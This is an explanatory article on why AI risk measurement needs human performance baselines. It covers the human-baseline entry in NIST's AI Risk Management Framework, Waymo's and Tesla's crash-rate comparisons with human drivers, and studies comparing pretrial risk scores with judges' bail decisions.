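# Missing human performance baselines in AI risk measurement under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

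## What NIST's framework says about human baselines

A human baseline is a measurement of how well people do a task, used as the comparison for an AI system that does the task or helps with it. Drivers crash and doctors miss tumours, so a claim that a machine makes driving or diagnosis safer depends on both the machine's error rate and people's. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and standards. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) counts the human baseline among the things that make AI risk hard to measure.

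The framework is voluntary. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST wrote it for organizations of any size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. NIST defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good or bad. Most of the practical advice is in the Core, which has four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the context in which a system will work), Measure (testing and monitoring) and Manage (deciding what to do about the risks).

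### Two sentences

Section 1.2.1 of the AI RMF lists seven difficulties in measuring AI risk. The first six are third-party software and data, emergent risks, the lack of agreed metrics, the differences between early and late stages of a system's life, the gap between laboratory and real use, and systems too opaque to inspect. The seventh entry, "Human baseline", is two sentences long.

NIST writes that managing the risk of AI systems meant to augment or replace human activity, such as decision making, requires "some form of baseline metrics for comparison". Here, replacing means that the AI does the task instead of a person, and augmenting means that a person does it with the AI's help. NIST adds that baselines are hard to systematize because AI systems carry out different tasks than humans do, and perform tasks differently.

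The entry contains no method for producing a baseline, no metric and no threshold that a system would have to beat. It also doesn't specify whose performance counts, whether the average worker's, the best specialist's, or that of whoever is on duty. One can defend the brevity, since NIST meant the framework to fit every sector, and a method that suited both lending and surgery would probably be too vague to use. But for risk tolerance (how much risk an organization is ready to bear), NIST refers readers to the guidelines of their own sector or profession, and the baseline entry includes no similar referral.

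Of the two reasons for the difficulty, the difference in tasks is the greater obstacle. If an AI system and a person do different tasks, there may be no like-for-like comparison. A radiologist reads a scan, pulls up the patient's earlier ones and phones the surgeon, while a program may only mark one kind of shadow on one kind of image. Counting the radiologist's errors in marking those shadows would measure only a fragment of the radiologist's job. A difference in method is less of an obstacle, since an auditor can count the mistakes in two bookkeepers' books even if they work in different ways. Method becomes a problem mainly when it leads to different kinds of mistakes.

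NIST begins the list by warning that being unable to measure an AI risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or low. This applies when a human baseline is missing. If a hospital has never counted its doctors' errors, it cannot call a new program dangerous merely because the program makes some, nor can the vendor call the program safe because doctors make mistakes too.

### What the comparison decides

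Some invented numbers show how much hangs on the baseline. Suppose a program screens scans for a disease, and among 1,000 patients who have the disease it misses 80, or 8%. If the people who now do the screening miss 12%, they miss 120 such patients, and putting the program in their place means 40 fewer missed cases. If they miss 4%, the same program means 40 more. Let every missed case do the same harm *c*, and let *h* be the human miss rate. The change in expected harm per sick patient is then

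(0.08 − *h*) × *c*.

The developer can test the program for years and measure the 8% to two decimal places, but would still need *h*, the rate at which people miss, to know whether the program raises or lowers this risk. The estimate of *h* doesn't have to be precise. A range of 10% to 15% is enough to show that the program lowers the risk, but a range of 4% to 12% is not, because it includes rates both above and below 8%.

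A further choice is whether to compare the AI system with a person or with the status quo, meaning how the task was done, and how well, before the system arrived. This choice can change the result. Suppose a single reader misses 12%, but the hospital has always had a second reader check every scan, and the pair together miss 6%. The program, which misses 8%, is then better than a single reader but worse than the pair it would replace. A study that tests readers one at a time would wrongly make the program look like an improvement for this hospital, even if all its data were accurate.

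For augmentation, the comparison is between a person with the AI and a person alone. The program's own miss rate does not supply either number. A reader who misses 12% unaided might miss 5% with the program's help by catching some of what the program overlooked, or 14% after learning to skim whatever the program has cleared. NIST recognizes both possibilities in Appendix C of the AI RMF, on human-AI interaction. It writes that under certain conditions, such as in judgments that rest on perception, the AI can amplify human biases, making decisions more biased than those of "the AI or human alone". If the team is carefully organized, the two can complement each other and do better overall. Telling which has happened requires knowing how the human does alone, but NIST does not ask for that measurement in the appendix. It comes closest when it notes that data on how often and why people overrule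 an AI system may be useful to collect.

The program and the people can also have equal error rates but different levels of risk. Suppose both miss 8 cases in 100. If each of the people's misses does one unit of harm, their total is 8. If six of the program's misses do one unit each and the other two are fast-growing tumours that do 20 each, its total is 46. The program's risk is then almost six times as large, because NIST's definition of risk includes the size of the consequences. In its discussion of reliability, NIST makes the related point that measurement should take into account that certain types of failure cause greater harm. False alarms also need a separate count, since a program could match people on misses while sending twice as many healthy patients for a biopsy.

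For augmentation in particular, it matters which patients the reader and the program each miss. If both miss the same eight patients, working together won't catch any of them. If they miss different patients, each could in principle catch all of the other's misses. Distinguishing these cases requires case-by-case results for both on the same patients, because the two error rates don't show which patients each missed.

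Finding *h* is harder in some fields than in others. Crashes by human drivers leave police reports and insurance claims, though some minor collisions go unreported. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out what that defendant would have done if released.

### Tolerance, benchmarks and the Playbook

Of the comparisons in the Core, the one with the clearest pass mark measures a system against the organization's own risk tolerance rather than against people. Under MEASURE 2.6, an item in the Measure function, an organization should show that a system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance. The framework's rules would allow an organization that tolerates 10% misses to accept the invented program even if the staff it replaces miss only 4%. They would also allow an organization that tolerates 5% to reject the program and keep staff who miss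 12%.

A limit of this kind has some merit. Some harms are bad enough that "people do worse" is a poor excuse, and where people do a job very badly, beating them proves little. But while a fixed limit can be used to judge whether a risk is acceptable, a comparison with a human baseline is needed to tell whether introducing AI has made the risk larger or smaller.

Two other items come closer to calling for a human baseline. Under MAP 3, organizations should understand a system's expected benefits and costs "compared with appropriate benchmarks". A human baseline would be such a benchmark, but on a generous reading, so would the score of last year's model. Under MANAGE 2.1, organizations should consider viable non-AI alternatives, which surely include people doing the work as before, but the item does not call for measuring how well those alternatives perform. An organization without a baseline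 can at least record that it has none, since NIST wants risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured" to be properly documented under MEASURE 1.1.

NIST's Playbook, a companion to the framework and equally voluntary, breaks these items down into suggested actions. In its guidance on establishing context, NIST's *Map* suggests looking for alternatives without AI, such as "mostly-manual methods", that would lead to more trustworthy outcomes. It also suggests identifying whether an application will support or replace human decision making. This is a useful first step because it shows an organization which comparison it needs. A later suggestion is to test combinations of people and AI under conditions close to real ones. When AI is meant to support a person, an organization would also need to measure how that person performs alone.

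In its guidance on choosing metrics, NIST's *Measure* suggests that organizations assess and document "pre- vs post-deployment system performance". This compares the AI system only with itself, so it could show that the system got worse after deployment, but not whether it was ever better than the people who did the job before.

### How the entry came in

NIST added the entry on human baselines to its *AI Risk Management Framework* late, in the final text of January 2023. The initial draft of March 17, 2022, had a short passage on risk measurement that covered third-party data, harms that fall differently on different groups, changes over time and opaque systems. The second draft, dated August 18, 2022, added emergent risks and the gap between laboratory and real-world use. Neither draft's passage mentions a human baseline.

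Both drafts did include a comparison elsewhere, and it was more definite. In each, NIST wrote that an organization could decide whether AI was warranted "in comparison to the status quo" through a qualitative or quantitative analysis of benefits, costs and risks. MAP 3 in the second draft also referred to benefits and costs "compared with the status quo". The final version uses "appropriate benchmarks" there instead, and the phrase "status quo" no longer appears anywhere in the document. Between August and January, NIST therefore added an entry on why a comparison with people is hard and removed the wording that specified what to compare with. However, it made MANAGE 2.1 more specific by adding "non-AI", where the drafts had referred only to "viable alternative systems".

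NIST changed another passage in a way that fits the new entry. In the August draft, it stated as fact that AI systems make sense of information "more quickly and consistently than humans", and gave this as the reason organizations often use them to make decisions fairer. It included no measurement to support this claim about human performance. In the final text, NIST instead cautions that people often perceive AI systems as more objective than humans, "whether correct or not".

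It is not clear who proposed the baseline entry. The suggestion may have come from the written comments on the second draft, which NIST accepted until September 29, 2022, from the public workshop it held on October 18 and 19, or from its own staff. It did not come from Avanade, a technology consultancy that annotated both drafts in detail. Avanade complained that the August draft's passage on measurement opened with mismatched metrics between business partners, which it considered only a minor source of difficulty.

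### Later advice and the revision

NIST has since returned to the subject in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman that lists open problems in AI measurement. It was published by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which develops ways to measure the capabilities and risks of leading AI models. The post is undated, but it quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, so it dates from July 2025 or later. Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations "lack relevant human or other non-AI baselines", and that nobody can interpret the results accurately without baselines. They give the example of a diagnostic tool, whose accuracy one would compare with that of expert physicians.

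Keller and colleagues go further than the AI RMF in one respect, by suggesting that an AI system's performance could be compared with alternatives without AI or with people working with AI assistance. But they leave open which baselines would be appropriate. At least two and a half years after NIST wrote that baselines were difficult to systematize, its specialists still listed the choice of baseline as an unsolved problem. NIST now has a draft that addresses one part of the problem. It covers uplift studies, which are experiments that compare people who have access to an AI system with a control group that does not.

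The UK government's 2024 advice is to plan the baseline early. Once an office has switched to an AI tool, nobody there does the work the old way, so the old error rate is lost unless someone wrote it down. Where the tool augments staff, measuring their unaided work later may not recover that rate, because people who have used a tool for a year may no longer perform without it as they did before.

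NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which also carries an April 2026 announcement of a planned companion document for operators of critical infrastructure. The online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) states that the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes concerns the human baseline. NIST will revise the Playbook once the framework is finished.

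As of early December 2026, no revised draft appears to be public that would show whether NIST will keep the entry, so the two sentences of January 2023 stand as published. The vocabulary may change either way. NIST's November 9 bulletin on attacks against machine learning systems uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where its earlier documents used "artificial intelligence" (NIST, 2026).

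## Driverless cars and the human crash rate

A driverless taxi replaces its driver entirely, and few jobs have as long a record of human mistakes as driving. US police forces, insurers and road agencies have counted crashes for decades, but they don't count them the way driverless car companies do. Until 2025, federal rules required these companies to report almost any contact that might have caused damage, whereas human drivers who scrape bumpers often report nothing. The raw counts therefore understate human crashes relative to driverless ones.

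### Building a human crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, usually given per million miles. To compare human drivers with a driverless car, both numbers must come from driving similar to the car's, and nearly all the work goes into ensuring this. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) calculates human crash rates on this basis for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, using public police and mileage records. All six authors worked at Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

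The researchers had to decide which crashes to count, and calculated separate rates for seven outcomes, from any property damage up to death. They also had to count vehicles rather than crashes. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Drivers covered 3.2 trillion miles that year, so the rate was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless car company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the comparable human rate is 3.3. Using 1.9 would understate the human rate by more than 40%.

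Human crash rates based on police records are too low because drivers don't report every crash. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property. Suppose a driverless fleet has 2 injury crashes per million miles, all of them reported, and police records show 4 for human drivers. The reduction appears to be 50%. If 32% of the human crashes went unreported, police records include only 68% of them, so the actual human rate is 4/0.68 = 5.9 and the reduction is 1 − 2/5.9 = 66%.

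For minor crashes, this correction is very uncertain. Scanlon and colleagues also tried an estimate from a study that installed recording equipment in people's cars, which suggested that 84% of property-damage crashes went unreported. Raising the unreported share from 60% to 84% increases the multiplier for the police count from 2.5 to more than 6. This uncertainty is a good reason to compare injury crashes instead, although some of those also go unreported, mostly ones with minor or moderate injuries, according to Blincoe and colleagues.

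The remaining steps restrict which human driving is counted. Waymo's public service ran only on surface streets at the time, so Scanlon and colleagues left out freeways. They also left out heavy trucks and motorcycles, and used county records for the cities. They had to apply each exclusion to both crashes and miles, because dropping freeway crashes but keeping freeway miles would make the human rate too low. Place and road type make a large difference. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* that the fatal crash rate was 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston, and on average 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways.

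### Waymo's comparison

Waymo applies these methods to its own fleet and publishes the results and the underlying data. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% lower and amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over that distance. Waymo's researchers developed the method in journal papers. The first, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types.

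The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo applies the 32% correction for unreported injury crashes and weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for time of day, because the public mileage records give only annual averages.

The figure of 0.67 is based on about 180 injury crashes. If those crashes were independent, the uncertainty from chance alone would put the reduction at roughly 80% to 85%. The human rate is less certain. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward confidence interval for the correction, and that under-reporting may differ between cities.

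Differences in the human rate also explain most of the variation between cities in Waymo's reported reductions. Waymo's cars had slightly fewer injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix (0.56) than in San Francisco (0.67), but Waymo reports a smaller reduction for Phoenix (71%) than for San Francisco (90%) because the human rate it uses for San Francisco is more than three times as high.

The human crash rate in this comparison includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, especially on deaths, since Blincoe and colleagues attribute about a third of road deaths in 2019 to alcohol. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a local rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The age of the human-driven cars seems to matter less. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, the company's cars had 92% fewer injury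 claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, addressed the reporting gap by removing minor crashes from the driverless count rather than adding unreported crashes to the human one. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles, which gives a rate of 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

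For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' overall result is close to Waymo's, but they report far lower crash rates for human drivers than Waymo does, especially in San Francisco.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Unreported human crashes | raises the human injury rate | drops driverless crashes that people would not report |
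| Human driving compared, San Francisco | weighted towards Waymo's own routes | whole urban area, including Oakland |
| Human injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Driverless injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Reduction, San Francisco | 90% | 76% |
| Reduction, all areas | 82% | 81% |

Correcting Teoh and colleagues' 1.27 for under-reporting raises it to only about 1.9, which closes little of the gap with 6.71. Much of the rest presumably comes from the area and the weighting, since Waymo drives a lot in dense districts where people crash often. The choice of area is debatable, but each driverless rate should be compared with the human rate built to match it. Dividing Waymo's 0.67 by 1.27 would suggest a reduction of only 47%, because the 0.67 includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues would often have left out.

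The researchers judged the crashes themselves, but they relied on Waymo for the written accounts of its crashes and for its mileage, which only Waymo can supply. IIHS's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), notes that other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The judgements about what a reasonable person would report are also subjective, but they probably don't favour Waymo, because the researchers counted every "maybe" against it.

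Empty cars are a harder problem because a human-driven car always has at least one person who can get hurt, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect using crashes from all operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes, against 66% of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Jang studied the severity of crashes, not their frequency, so this doesn't mean that empty cars account for 42% of Waymo's 82% reduction. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and its own airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, so empty cars probably don't explain most of the reduction.

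NIST's remark that AI systems perform tasks differently than people also applies to the kinds of crashes driverless cars have. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Tesla's miles between crashes

Tesla's best-known safety figures are for Autopilot, which augments a human driver by steering and braking while the driver watches the road. The useful comparison is therefore with similar drivers on the same roads without Autopilot. From 2018, Tesla instead published the average miles between crashes with Autopilot on, alongside figures for Teslas without it and for all US vehicles.

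Critics objected that people use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile anyway. In one analysis, adjusting for freeway driving shrank a claimed 43% reduction in the crash rate to 10%. Adjusting for drivers' age would have raised the reported crash rates by 11%. The analysis could not compare Teslas with the general public, because it was unclear how severe a crash had to be for Tesla to count it.

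*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) examines Tesla's January 2023 revision of its past crash figures. Tesla had previously separated cars driven without Autopilot by whether other safety features, such as automatic braking, were on, and the revision merged these into one group. Tesla also removed duplicates and crashes too mild to set off an airbag or a similar restraint. The revision made the count cleaner, but it did not separate freeways from city streets, the adjustment that had made the most difference.

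### Why deaths are harder

People are killed on US roads about once every 80 million miles, so even a large fleet can drive for a long time without showing much. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles without a death would show that a fleet was safer than human drivers. Let *r* be the human death rate per mile. If deaths occur independently, a fleet no safer than people has a probability of e^(−*rn*) of driving *n* miles without one. Setting this to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives

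*rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so *n* ≈ 3/*r*.

RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's total is just short of that, at 271.3 million. NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025) gives a human rate of 1.26 for 2023, which lowers the requirement to about 238 million miles. A single death would raise the 275 million requirement to about 435 million, and Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions, including ones no longer in use.

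The national rate is the wrong baseline because it counts people killed on every kind of road, whereas the other comparisons here count vehicles in crashes on city streets. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles through 2024 would have included about one fatal crash. Waymo had none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have had about a one in three chance of having none.

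Over 271 million miles, the same human rate would give about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars had been in no more than one, that would be fairly strong evidence of a lower rate, though Waymo's mix of cities has changed since 2024. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, saying it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its closest published figure combines crashes with serious injury or death, and is 95% below the human rate, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. This is encouraging about severe crashes generally, but a few recent ones may be missing because Waymo classifies them from police reports that do not always arrive in time.

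### The freeway restriction

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The ban was the second halt to Waymo's California freeway rides in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

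None of this conflicts with the 82%. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, and it would not have included an incident without a collision anyway. This failure also has no obvious human baseline, because a person who strays into a closure and backs out usually leaves no record. Human drivers mostly err one at a time, whereas cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure. An average over hundreds of millions of miles hides that difference.

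*From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, has since extended the human benchmarks to freeways, so a comparison there should become possible as Waymo's mileage grows. That comparison would still cover only crashes. A Waymo car that drove into a closure and stopped without hitting anything would slightly improve the company's rate, because it would add miles but no crash.

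## Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

When US police arrest someone, a judge decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which uses age, criminal history and similar facts to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge still makes the decision, so the score augments human decision making, the one human activity that NIST's baseline entry gives as an example.

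The scores have some predictive power. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, cite results for six pretrial tools. Given one defendant who goes on to cause trouble and one who doesn't, the tools rate the first as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the records of judges' mistakes have a worse gap than the records of drivers' crashes. Researchers can estimate the number of unreported crashes because those crashes happened, while what a jailed defendant would have done if released is hypothetical.

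### One hundred defendants

Suppose a judge hears 100 cases, releases 70 defendants and detains 30. Fourteen of the 70 miss a court date or are rearrested, which researchers call misconduct.

| | Misconduct if released | No misconduct if released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Detained | unknown | unknown | 30 |

The judge made 14 mistakes by releasing people who then caused trouble, and between 0 and 30 more by detaining people who would have caused none. The judge's error rate is therefore between 14% and 44%, and better record keeping would not narrow the range. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called such data selectively labelled in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), because outcomes are recorded only for cases that received one of the possible decisions.

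The judge's error rate depends on how the 30 detained defendants would have behaved if released. If they had behaved like the 70 who were released, 20% of them, or 6 people, would have caused trouble. The judge would then have detained 24 people needlessly, and the error rate would be 38%. But judges see things that aren't in the file. If this judge detained people after hearing them threaten a witness, far more than 6 of the 30 might have caused trouble. Matching defendants by age and charge doesn't solve this, since it uses only what is in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the problem remains in current statistical work. If judges act on unrecorded information, the paper derives ranges. A single figure requires assuming that released and detained defendants with the same recorded details would have behaved alike.

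The missing outcomes also make it hard to evaluate an algorithm that would have chosen differently. Suppose it would also release 70 people, including 60 whom the judge released, and 9 of those 60 caused trouble. The judge jailed the other 10, so the algorithm's total could be anything from 9 to 19, either better or worse than the judge's 14.

Real bail decisions are more complicated than this table shows. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a judge often sets a sum of money, and the defendant goes to jail only if he can't raise it. Detention therefore partly reflects poverty. The recorded outcomes are also flawed, because rearrests depend on how heavily the police patrol an area, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure.

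### Online volunteers against COMPAS

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by asking people to make predictions only about defendants whose later conduct is known. Dressel and Farid did this in 2018 for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts had used on more than a million offenders. They paid 400 people online to each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predict who would reoffend within two years. On average, the participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Pooling the participants' answers raised their accuracy to 67%, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), and a formula using only age and number of prior convictions did as well as COMPAS.

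Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that this result, which looked bad for the software, depended on how people were tested. They repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied the conditions. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right, which judges seldom learn. On the original data, participants scored 64% with this feedback and 62% without it, a small difference.

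Feedback made a large difference when participants had to predict violent crime in the same county. Only 11% of these defendants were rearrested for a violent offence, compared with 48% for any offence. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83%, and participants without it 60%. Lin and colleagues had told everyone about the 11%, but people still expected far too much violence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think feedback probably explains why Dressel and Farid's participants did so well. Judging by Lin and colleagues' figures, the nearly even split in the original data mattered at least as much.

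The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that predicted no violence by anyone would score the same. A better test is whether people and tools can rank defendants by risk. For one group of people on probation, Lin and colleagues gave participants descriptions covering ten risk factors, such as employment and drinking. The half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison or jail, only slightly more than the 50% expected from a random half. The corresponding figure was 74% for an existing risk tool and 80% for the researchers' own statistical model.

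None of these people were judges. They also read tidy summaries in which every fact was relevant, whereas a judge has to weigh police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner in court. The summaries probably make human performance look better than it would be in court, though a judge also has experience and can notice things that no summary mentions. The human baseline for predicting violent crime in Broward County is 83% or 60%, depending on the test, and neither figure measures how well judges predict it in court.

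### Lenient and strict judges in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases and used differences in judges' release rates. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

The method is known as contraction. The invented judge above released 70 of 100 defendants, with 14 cases of misconduct. Suppose a more lenient colleague releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 18 of them commit misconduct. The algorithm then selects for detention the 10 of those 80 that it rates riskiest. If 6 of the 10 were among the 18, that leaves 70 people released and 12 cases of misconduct, two fewer than under the stricter judge. The outcomes for all 80 are known because the lenient judge released them.

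This method works only if defendants are assigned to judges close enough to randomly and the lenient judge is no better than the others at using unrecorded information. If she is unusually good at spotting dangerous people in court, some of the credit given to the algorithm belongs to her. The method can also only simulate jailing more of the defendants a lenient judge released. Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved, and they tried several assumptions.

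"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, releasing those with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They also gave a lot of weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for minor offenses and jail low-risk people facing serious charges. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest.

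### What judges are trying to do

All of this treats a judge's decision as a prediction, but a judge may know that a defendant is likely to miss court and release him anyway, because he would lose his job in jail or has children at home. The comparison with the algorithm counts that release as an error. If judges pursue aims that the researchers left out, an algorithm can predict misconduct better than they do and still make worse decisions.

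Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly to limit this problem. Sentencing involves punishment and deterrence, but New York law directed bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges might have had other aims despite the law, so the researchers also checked some of those. The algorithm could reduce racial disparities in jailing and still achieve its gains, and the gains remained when the researchers accounted for the possibility that judges cared about defendants' jobs and marriages.

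The most interesting evidence from Kleinberg and colleagues comes from a second model, trained to predict what the judges would decide rather than what defendants would do. Following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. Because the model was trained on those decisions, it would reproduce any general preference for mercy, so such a preference cannot easily explain the difference. In the working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) conclude that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. However, the model would also leave out any good reason that applied to only one defendant. The result is therefore strong evidence against explanations based on aims that judges share, but weaker evidence against those based on aims that depend on the case.

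Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing them with an algorithm where they make those mistakes would improve decisions. Whether to replace human decisions altogether depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct, which is a policy choice that data can't settle.

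### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial avoids most of these assumptions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, showed the court a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The score is based on age and nine facts about criminal history, and a formula turns it into a recommendation. The judge can release the defendant on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or require cash bail.

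The trial cannot reveal the judge's error rate either, but it can reveal how the score changes it. Take the invented judge again, with 56 people released who caused no trouble and 14 who did. Suppose the same judge decides 100 more cases with the score and releases 58 who cause no trouble and 13 who do. Because chance decided which cases came with a score, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Call that number *N*. The judge needlessly detained *N* − 56 people without the score and *N* − 58 with it. *N* is unknown, but it drops out of the difference:

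(*N* − 58) − (*N* − 56) = −2.

So the score prevented two needless detentions and one case of misconduct, or three errors per 100 cases. *N* must be at least 58, so the judge needlessly detained at least 2 people without the score. The judge's own error rate could still be anything from 16% to 44%, which is almost as uncertain as before. The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that the scores a judge sees in some cases don't influence other cases. To make the second assumption more plausible, the researchers used only first arrests.

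In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. They found that seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Those decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw the score, compared with 69.9% when the judge did not, but the judge made about as many errors either way.

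No group in the trial had its bail decisions made by the score alone, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues could only put limits on how well it would have done. Their 2024 preprint reports 943 cases that the judge decided without the score. The judge's decision matched the score's recommendation in 659 of them, so both were right or both were wrong. In 195 cases the judge released someone for whom the score recommended cash bail, and the records show what that person did. In the other 89, the judge demanded cash bail and the score recommended release. The records don't show what those people would have done if released without bail, so either the judge or the score could have been wrong in each case. This makes the difference in their error rates uncertain by about 19 percentage points from this group alone. Data from the second group narrow the range.

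Even so, the limits were tight enough to show that the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. It would not have caught significantly more of the people who went on to be rearrested. If one considers needless bail at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then rearrested, the judge is clearly better. Below that, the data don't settle it, and the score was not clearly better at any weighting between 0.01 and 100. The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model far weaker than today's, to decide the same cases, and it too was harsher than the judge.

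This study and the New York one compared different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues built their own algorithm and set it to release defendants at the same rate as the judges. The Dane County score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A tool that recommends bail that much more often will usually recommend it needlessly more often too, even if it ranks defendants well. Some of the score's poor performance may therefore be due to the threshold the county chose.

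The score also did not rank defendants very well, according to the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Rates of missed court dates differed surprisingly little between defendants with low and high scores. Across the full trial, 28% of defendants were arrested for a new crime when the court had the score and 27% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Time in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not change either.

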